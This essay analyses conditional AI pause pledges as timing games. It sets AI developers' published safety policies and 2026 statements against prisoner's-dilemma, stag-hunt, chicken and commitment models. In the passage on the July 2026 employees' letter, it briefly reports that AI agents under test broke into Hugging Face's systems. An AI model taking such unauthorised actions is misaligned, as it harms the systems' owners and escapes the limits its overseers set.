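# Conditional AI pause pledges and the wait for a rival to halt first

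## Pause pledges as games of timing

A conditional pause pledge is a promise by an AI developer or a government to stop building more capable AI past some dangerous level if its rivals stop too. The condition is there because a company that stops alone may lose its customers, and a state may lose its military edge, to a rival that carries on and exposes everybody to the danger anyway. But if each side waits for proof that the other has stopped, both can keep their word without ever stopping.

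Economists and biologists have studied contests like this for decades as timing games, in which the players choose when to act. In a *war of attrition*, waiting hurts each side, but the side that gives way last gains more. Strikes, lawsuits and price wars often work this way. In a *preemption game*, each side benefits from acting before its rival, so both act too early. A pause pledge can create either kind of contest, depending on its wording and on what each side stands to gain or lose. Determining which kind it creates requires a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

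### The parts of a pledge

Suppose two developers, A and B, are similarly strong. A announces that it will stop training stronger models once any model can do most of an AI researcher's job, provided independent inspectors find that B has stopped. It also says it will start again when outside scientists agree that stronger models are controllable. Each of the five parts of this announcement can fail separately.

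The *capability threshold* is the level of AI ability at which the halt should take effect. The *condition* is what B has to do, and *confirmation* is the evidence that satisfies A that B has met it. Because this evidence takes time to gather, there is a *confirmation lag* between B's halt and A's acceptance that the halt is real. The *halt* means stopping work that raises the capability of a developer's strongest models, so A may keep selling its existing models. *Resumption* covers when and how the work starts again.

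A public appeal can leave several of these unspecified. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes an October 2025 call by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability) until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. The call includes a threshold and a resumption rule but doesn't specify who would stop first or who would check.

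The order of stopping depends on how a developer words the condition. In a *simultaneous pledge* ("I will halt if you will"), both halts take effect together. In a *sequential pledge* ("I will halt after yours is confirmed"), the other side must halt first. The two can sound much the same in a press release.

Even a pair of simultaneous pledges does not guarantee a halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that when two players each adopt the rule "imitate the other player", two different outcomes satisfy both rules, and nothing determines which one occurs. Two developers who have each promised to halt if the other will are in the same position, because they keep their promises whether both halt or both continue. A shared date would solve this problem, but it would not help two developers with sequential pledges, who need one side to go first.

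### One payoff table, three games

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to halt or continue. The table below shows their payoffs, with A's first in each cell. A payoff sums up everything the developer cares about, including profit, security and the risk of disaster.

| | B halts | B runs on |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A runs on** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The sizes of the payoffs are invented, and their order is what matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the same warning about its own tables. The sizes matter only when a side has to weigh probabilities.

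With these payoffs, A does better by running on, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 4 if B halts, and 1 instead of 0 if B runs on. The same goes for B, so both run on and get 1 each, although halting together would have given them 4 each. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which *Against racing to AGI* identifies as a central tenet of the case for racing and then disputes. Both running on is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If A switched to halting while B ran on, A would drop from 1 to 0.

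If the payoff for running alone drops from 5 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, A prefers to halt when B halts, because it gets 4 rather than 3, but still prefers to run when B runs. This is an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt after a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. It has two Nash equilibria, both halting and both running, and both sides prefer the first. Either side may still run because it doubts that the other will halt. With these payoffs, A should halt only if it thinks B is more likely than not to halt. If the payoff for running together rises from 1 to 2, A needs to be more than two-thirds sure that B will halt.

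Running alone could lose value for several reasons. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, works through one of them. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace of development. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss, such as a catastrophic accident. Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's expected prize by (½ − x) × (first prize − second prize), where x is the slower country's chance of arriving first. If the first prize is worth 10, the second 2, and x is one quarter, this gain is 2. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 2 and an assurance game if it is above 2. Two governments that expect the same prizes can therefore be playing different games because they judge the danger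 differently.

The third version restores the payoff for running alone to 5 and lowers the payoff for running together from 1 to −2. A still wants to run if B halts, but if B runs, A would rather halt and get 0 than run too and get −2. This game is called *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In each of its two obvious equilibria, one side halts and the other runs, and each side prefers the equilibrium in which it runs.

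Chicken also has an equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, meaning that each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If B halts two times in three, A expects about 2.7 whether it halts or runs, so it is willing to do either. When both play this way, both run one time in nine, and each side expects 2.7, compared with 4 from a joint halt. This can describe real behaviour even if neither side deliberately randomises, because B's choice will look random to A if A does not know exactly how B values the outcomes.

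| Game | Both halt | Run alone | Both run | Halt alone | Best reply if the rival halts | Best reply if the rival runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Run | Run |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Halt | Run |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | −2 | 0 | Run | Halt |

Researchers disagree about which row describes AI, partly because they have different situations in mind. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. A pause pledge shares features with all three games.

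All three rows are based on the assumption that halting together beats running together, without which a pledge would have no purpose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from a payoff table where this doesn't hold. In a single round, two unsafe developers get 2 each and two safe ones get 1 each, an ordering game theorists call deadlock. The experiment becomes a dilemma only over the whole race, because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Once that risk can reach about 13 per cent, two safe developers do better in total than two unsafe ones, even though unsafe play still has the higher payoff in every round.

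### Halting without assurance

The last column of the table matters most for a side that has no good reason to expect its rival to halt. That side has to compare halting alone with both sides racing on, and it will halt first only if halting alone is better.

Roussel and colleagues separate the two comparisons. They model two states that either race, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. Each state has a "cooperation threshold", which is how bad losing control of AI would have to be for it to pause if its rival were pausing, and a "unilateral break threshold", which is how bad it would have to be for the state to pause even if its rival kept racing. In the terms of the table, a state crosses the first when it prefers halting together to running alone, and the second when it prefers halting alone to running together. If both states are above both thresholds, each pauses whatever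 the other does, a case the paper calls Safe Harmony. If each would pause only if the other did, they are in the Trust world, which is the assurance game. In a third world, confusingly named Preemption, a race is the only stable result. In the fourth, Subversion, the leader in AI capability pauses while the follower races to catch up. A poll or a speech showing that a government would accept a mutual pause is evidence only about the cooperation threshold.

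Suppose each month of development is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game with the same payoffs. A developer that expects its rival to keep running gets 1 each month by running and would get 0 by halting. It loses nothing by holding out, so the model predicts that it never halts. Chicken predicts a late halt, because each month that both developers run leaves a side 2 worse off than giving way would.

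It therefore matters whether halting alone is ever better than racing on together, and the published models mostly assume the answer. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries bear the full shared cost as soon as either accelerates. A country that holds back alone therefore avoids none of the danger and reduces its chance of winning the prize. With the numbers used above, two accelerating countries each expect 6 minus the shared cost, while a country that holds back alone expects 4 minus the same cost. Holding back alone is thus worse by 2, however severe the accident. Greater danger can turn this model from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but never into chicken.

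*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It assumes that the first superintelligent system determines the outcome for everyone, good or bad. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. The threshold falls to 1 per cent if disaster is 99 times as bad. The post concludes that a treaty is feasible in game-theoretic terms and that verification and assurance are the hard part. Yet if a rival keeps racing, racing is still the best response unless disaster is certain. In a reply to a reader, the author accepts that this depends on the assumption about the first system. If the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, having one fewer developer would reduce the danger, and over a range of high risks pausing would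 be best whatever the rival did.

*Pause from Behind*, another forum post, assumes the opposite, that either side can reduce the risk of an AI takeover by pausing. Under certain conditions, the follower, who was likely to lose the race anyway, does best to pause alone. The disagreement is over how much safer the world becomes when one of two racers stops, a factual question that can't be settled with a payoff table.

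### Why the date matters

So far, A and B have each chosen once, at the same time. In practice, each side halts on a particular date, and one can often see the other's move before making its own. Abraham and colleagues list moves made at different times among the things their model leaves out.

The order of moves affects each game differently, and in the prisoner's dilemma it does not help. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* illustrates this with David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbour foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests. Game theorists rule out such empty promises by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means that a plan must still be in a player's interest at every point the game might reach. B's promise to halt once A has halted fails this test in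 the prisoner's dilemma, because B would then get 5 by continuing and only 4 by halting.

In the assurance game the same vow is credible, because B gets 4 by halting after A does and only 3 by running alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a first hunter who goes after the stag can count on the second to follow, so rational players should have no trouble cooperating. This is encouraging for pledges, but the conditions are demanding. A has to know that B's payoff for running alone is 3 rather than 5, and B has to be able to see A's halt. A's payoff is 0 until B has confirmed that halt.

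Chicken becomes a different game when players can choose when to halt. A developer that is running today can still halt next week, so its choice is how long to hold out. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, sets up the contest this way, with a strategy defined as a date for dropping out. Bonatti, in *Game Theory for Strategic Advantage*, a course at MIT, shows the step from one game to the other with two teams that want the same presentation slot, worth $10. Every round in which both fight costs each team $5, and a team that quits gets nothing. Each round on its own looks like chicken, except that two teams that quit together also get nothing, whereas two developers that halt together get 4 each. Reasoning back from the final round, Bonatti finds that "if we both know I'm going to win tomorrow, then I win today", because a team that is sure to lose later should quit at once and save its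 money.

When nobody knows who will win, both sides may hold out for a while. The useful quantity is then the *concession rate*, the chance per unit of time that a side gives way if it has not done so yet. If A loses 2 by waiting another month and would gain 20 if B halted, A is just willing to wait when B has a one-in-ten chance of halting that month. B's concession rate therefore depends on A's losses from waiting and A's gain if B halts. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021) uses the term in the same sense, and there too one bargainer's concession rate rises with the other's impatience.

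The payoffs can also change while the two developers wait. Continuing together may be worth 1 while models are fairly harmless and −2 once they are not. A halt could then come late after all, but because of the growing danger rather than the waiting itself. Both developers may foresee this halt. If it would keep whoever is ahead in the lead for as long as it lasts, each has a reason to speed up before it starts.

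## What developers have pledged and who must halt first

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have each published rules for what they will do when their models become dangerous. Some of the rules call for a halt and some depend on how rivals behave, but few do both. Working out who would have to stop first means reading the rules as closely as contracts and checking who judges whether each condition has been met.

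### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

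Under its charter, OpenAI would concede to a rival that was ahead, close to success and careful enough to deserve help. The rival would not have to halt, so AGI would still arrive, though with one fewer company rushing to build it. Because the charter names no outside judge, OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival met these conditions. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous models, gave no procedure for applying the clause. The clause is therefore closer to a statement of intent than to a working rule.

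### Anthropic's unconditional pledge and its withdrawal

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set no conditions for rivals to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the central promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A halt would begin if a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, without the matching safeguards, and would end once they were in place. Anthropic judged whether a model had reached the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause.

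In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy, giving several reasons (Anthropic, 2026). The thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the political mood favoured competitiveness over safety. One company might also be unable to build the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

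Anthropic gives a further reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. If that is right, halting alone is worse than racing on together, even for a developer that cares only about safety, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game and cannot be chicken. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so its argument is a forecast.

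Anthropic can be accused of breaking its word because it promised to stop if it could not make its models safe enough, then withdrew the promise as the harder thresholds came closer and the safeguards began to look unattainable. The promise was meant for that situation. Anthropic's account of the timing partly supports this charge, since it writes that it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. It says it could instead have defined the later safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

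*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy. The post adds that earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily have got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

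The older texts only partly support this. The 2023 version allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The October 2024 version had a wider one, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, as its board was entitled to do, rather than invoke an exception. Anthropic may have broken no rule, but its pledge was weaker than it sounded. A pledge that a developer can rewrite when rivals don't match it is conditional in practice, and a competitor deciding whether to rely on this one should have treated it that way from the start.

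Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also defended the company by pointing to its conduct. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei told critics in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms controlled by China. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence that it would keep a promise to stop, because in each case the company chose when to act and how much to give up.

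### Anthropic's clauses on competitors

The current pledge is in Appendix A of version 3.4, which sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. Two of them can require a delay, but only for models the policy calls "highly capable".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Models cross the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and in a way that points to still faster progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms, a doubled rate means two such gains in one year, or a factor of 81.

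**When Anthropic is in the lead.** This clause applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. No rival has to halt first, but the duty also ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

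**When competitors have strong safeguards.** This clause applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has built, or will soon build, a highly capable model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can. If two rivals have such models and only one can make that argument, the clause requires nothing. The pledge is therefore sequential, but rivals must first prove their safeguards rather than halt.

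Anthropic has pledged to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and it could copy it at similar or lower cost. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

The policy defines neither "clear evidence" nor "strong evidence". Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to know whether a clause applies, in which case it will use its best judgement. Both of the clauses that can require a delay do so only when the evidence is good, so Anthropic need not delay when it is in doubt. A rival that stays secretive can therefore keep Anthropic from being bound.

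Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power over who sits on the board. The board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other developers create anyway. If Anthropic has cut important information from the public version of a risk report for a highly capable model, outside experts must review the report. These reviewers publish their criticisms, but the policy gives them no power to stop a model.

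These rules came close to a test in November 2026. On 2 November, Anthropic reported in a filing for its stock market listing that it might be about to meet the research threshold and that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. It also warned that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing. Eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the finding rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not itself crossed the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

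Even so, Appendix A did not clearly oblige Anthropic to stop. A highly capable model may now be imminent, which would satisfy half of the clause on being in the lead. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei wrote that same month that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The clause on careful competitors requires strong evidence that all of them are safe. Neither clause requires a delay if several companies are close together and at least one cannot show that its models are safe, which is also when a race is most dangerous.

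Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. In its log of policy changes, it explains that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and that it made this clearer in version 3.1. Because these pauses would be optional, a rival cannot plan around them as it could if they were required.

### Safeguards that a careless rival can loosen

The pledge in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* looks more like an unconditional halt. OpenAI pledges to halt further development of a model that reaches "Critical", the highest danger level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal safety group advises on such decisions, and the company's leadership makes them.

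But the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the real-world risk has changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its standards, but a careless rival can still lead it to lower them, and OpenAI decides whether the conditions have been met.

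In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that it might not adopt them itself unless others did. It did not specify how many others would have to act, or whether they would have to act first.

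Anthropic's clause on careful competitors makes its duties stricter if every rival behaves well, while the OpenAI and Google DeepMind provisions loosen duties if a rival behaves badly. Both approaches have much the same effect, because one careless competitor is enough for a company looking for a reason to continue.

### Pacing and halting in 2026

During 2026, the public discussion moved from company rulebooks to joint action. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic said a real pause would need major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Anthropic was describing what a pause would require and did not promise to join one.

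On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not commit their employers to anything. The letter followed weeks of alarm after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), the appeal went to government because no company could credibly slow down alone, so the labs wanted a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

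Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, and says explicitly that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
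3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic has committed only to the first of the three steps. The other two are proposals, and they account for nearly all of the slowdown. The essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay within days. A joint slowdown is hard for China to accept when it comes with a plan to hold China back.

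*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, goes further on pacing than the first essay and is blunter about halting. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. It adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, it would stop. This remark is ambiguous, but it most naturally refers to the belief that AI can be built safely. On that reading, Anthropic promises to halt whether or not its rivals do, but the promise depends on a change of mind inside the company, which no outsider could observe or enforce.

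Amodei's essay also described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for anyone else (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposed that American companies be legally required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, roughly five times Anthropic's own 14-day wait, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

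Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A developer can keep improving models it has not released, so a pause in releases does not halt development. The training delay comes closer to a halt because it holds up work on a stronger model, but it is temporary and lets other research continue. Still, it counts against the view that no company can slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

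How much Anthropic would lose by halting for longer depends partly on whether it needs to lead. Amodei argues that a careful company can pull others towards better practice, a "race to the top", and that this works best when that company leads. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's race for the lead also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and points out that Amodei accepts that a race to the top still works from second place. If it works nearly as well from there, Anthropic could halt alone for longer than its policy assumes and keep most of its influence on other companies.

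On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Of all the 2026 statements, this one comes closest to naming a capability threshold and a rule for resumption. Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that developers could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. OpenAI's proposal binds nobody until others agree, whereas under its 2018 charter the company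 would have stood aside without asking its rival to stop.

On 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that the US industry should not fully pause except as part of a global move that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) quotes him calling the chances of China joining "very low", "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, describes the condition as a verifiable global freeze. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he also doubted such an agreement would last. He preferred other ways of slowing development, including national regulation and export controls on chips.

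A week earlier Amodei had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two statements are compatible if a pause is undesirable only when China doesn't join, but together they give China little reason to expect the United States to pause. They also leave unclear whether both countries would stop on an agreed date or the United States would wait until inspectors had confirmed that China had stopped.

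Anthropic may soon say more about its position. In its October roadmap, the company promises a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The table sorts the texts by who must act first. "Unconditional" means no rival has to halt or adopt safeguards beforehand. Companies' commitments either depend on what rivals do or are unconditional but have a narrow trigger or an exit. The simultaneous halts and slowdowns are all still proposals or descriptions of what a pause would require.

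| Text | Standing | Trigger | What rivals must do | What ends the halt or delay | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Commitment | A careful rival is close to AGI | Be ahead | Not stated | Unconditional |
| Anthropic policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Commitment, withdrawn | Dangerous model without matching safeguards | Nothing | Safeguards in place | Unconditional, but open to revision |
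| Anthropic, Appendix A: in the lead | Commitment | Highly capable model, no competitor close | Be well behind | Strong safety argument, or loss of the lead | Unconditional while the lead lasts |
| Anthropic, Appendix A: careful competitors | Commitment | Highly capable model, all such competitors safe | Show strong safeguards | Matching their protection | Sequential |
| OpenAI *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | Commitment | "Critical" capability | Nothing, but a careless release can loosen the rules | Adequate safeguards specified | Unconditional, with an exit |
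| Google DeepMind framework, 2025 | Conditional safeguards, not a halt | Dangerous capability levels | Adopt similar protection | Does not apply | Not stated |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Commitment to pacing | Each model that advances the frontier | Nothing | 14 days pass | Unconditional |
| Anthropic on a global pause, June 2026 | Description of what a pause needs | Not stated | Stop at the same time, verifiably | Not stated | Simultaneous |
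| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Proposal for pacing | Not stated | Accept the same rules | Not stated | Simultaneous |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Proposal | An agreed limit on ability | Accept the same limit | Adequate safeguards shown | Simultaneous |
| Amodei on China, December 2026 | Statement of position | Not stated | Join a verifiable global freeze | Not stated | Simultaneous, or sequential if confirmation must come first |

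## Why two pledges to halt second produce no halt

Suppose developers A and B have both passed the capability threshold, and each has pledged to halt once inspectors confirm that the other has halted. The inspectors report at the end of every month. In January both developers are running, so neither has to halt in February. The same can happen every month after that, even if both developers sincerely want a halt.

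If confirmation takes a month, A and B must each halt a month after the other, so no pair of dates fits both pledges. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a similar example from retailing, in which two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

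Yet the same rule would keep both developers halted if they had already halted. Suppose each developer copies what the inspectors found the other doing the month before. The table shows the results of this rule from three starting positions.

| January | February | March | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run | Both run | Both run | Neither ever halts |
| Both halt | Both halt | Both halt | The halt lasts |
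| A halts, B runs | A runs, B halts | A halts, B runs | They take turns |

The monthly rule never changes a position in which both developers are running or both have halted, so these positions are called *rest points*. Two simultaneous pledges are consistent with either one. Under the monthly rule, the starting position determines which occurs, and AI developers start out running, so they keep running.

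A could end the deadlock by halting in January and staying halted through February. B would then halt in February, and the halt would last. But A's pledge doesn't require this, and A would spend January halted alone. A pledge to halt second can lead to a halt if the rival is willing to go first, but not if the rival has made the same pledge.

Better inspection doesn't remove the deadlock either. Perfect inspectors who reported instantly would find that both developers were still running. They would help only if one developer was already considering halting first, because its rival could then respond sooner.

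### Pledges that respond to other pledges

Neither developer halts because each pledge takes effect only after the other has halted. A pledge can instead depend on what the other developer has promised, which each developer can read before either halts.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how this could succeed even in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a computer program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's text. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two developers who did this would halt and get 4 each. If A switched to a program that always chooses to run, B's program would detect the difference and choose to run too, leaving A with 1. Neither side gains by switching, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a *program equilibrium*. This gives an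 exact meaning to the promise "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

Requiring identical text is fragile, since a single extra comma would stop both programs from cooperating. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed this requirement by having programs prove things about each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study one such program, which defects unless it can prove, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. It never cooperates with a program that defects, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. Critch and his colleagues intend such programs partly as models of human institutions, such as companies that read each other's bylaws.

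Two copies of this program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. They look as stuck as two developers who have each pledged to halt second, because each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that the proof they need exists. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by the theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate.

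The programs avoid the deadlock because each can work out from the other's text what the other will do, whereas a sequential pledge requires evidence that the other party has already halted, which reasoning cannot provide before anyone halts. Exact wording also matters in ways that are hard to foresee. Critch and colleagues consider another program that cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same logic, two copies of that program defect against each other.

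Kalai and colleagues extend the idea from programs to any device that commits a player in advance. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and fight everyone else, while tough lawyers always fight. Because the lawyers know each other's types, both spouses do well to hire flexible ones, even if the divorce is a prisoner's dilemma.

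Kalai and colleagues' general result is a *folk theorem*, the game theory term for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. In any two-player game, the right commitment devices can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. A joint halt qualifies because it gives each developer 4, and each can guarantee itself only 1. Both running also qualifies, so the devices make a halt possible but not certain. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people usually settle on one outcome by talking first and then signing the same contract, which takes effect only if both sign.

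### Why "strong evidence" is not enough

These results depend on pledges that the other side can read, that lead to a definite action, and that nobody can change afterwards. Kalai and colleagues imagine a newspaper that accepts an advertisement only if it sets a price for every advertisement a competitor might place. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists practical problems with program-style commitments, including code that the other side can't fully inspect and code that its owner can modify after inspection.

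Partial openness still helps players cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave programs incomplete information about their opponents in a prisoner's dilemma. The more information the programs had about each other, the more cooperation the players could sustain. With no information, the game was the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which both players defect.

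A clause that depends on "strong evidence" about competitors, like the one in Anthropic's policy, doesn't fully meet any of the three conditions. If B copied that clause word for word, Tennenholtz's program would detect the match and cooperate. Under the clause, however, each company would still be examining the other's safeguards, and neither would have to delay anything until it was satisfied with them.

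A also couldn't tell from B's text what B would do, because the clause doesn't define "strong evidence". B's executives might require 70 per cent confidence or 99 per cent. Even if A guessed correctly, B could rewrite the clause after A had relied on it.

### Confirming the confirmation

Two developers who saw the problem might drop their pledges to halt second and agree to halt on the same date. Each would then need to know that the other had accepted the date. Each would also need to know that its own acceptance had reached the other, which might otherwise back out.

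Computer scientists study this difficulty as the *coordinated attack problem*. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) credits Jim Gray with formalising it in 1978 and describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. In Halpern and Moses's version, from *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. B sends an acknowledgement but won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so A has to acknowledge that too, and so on.

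No number of delivered messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan could guarantee one, and take the plan that needs the fewest deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the receiver must attack even if the message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan needs the fewest deliveries.

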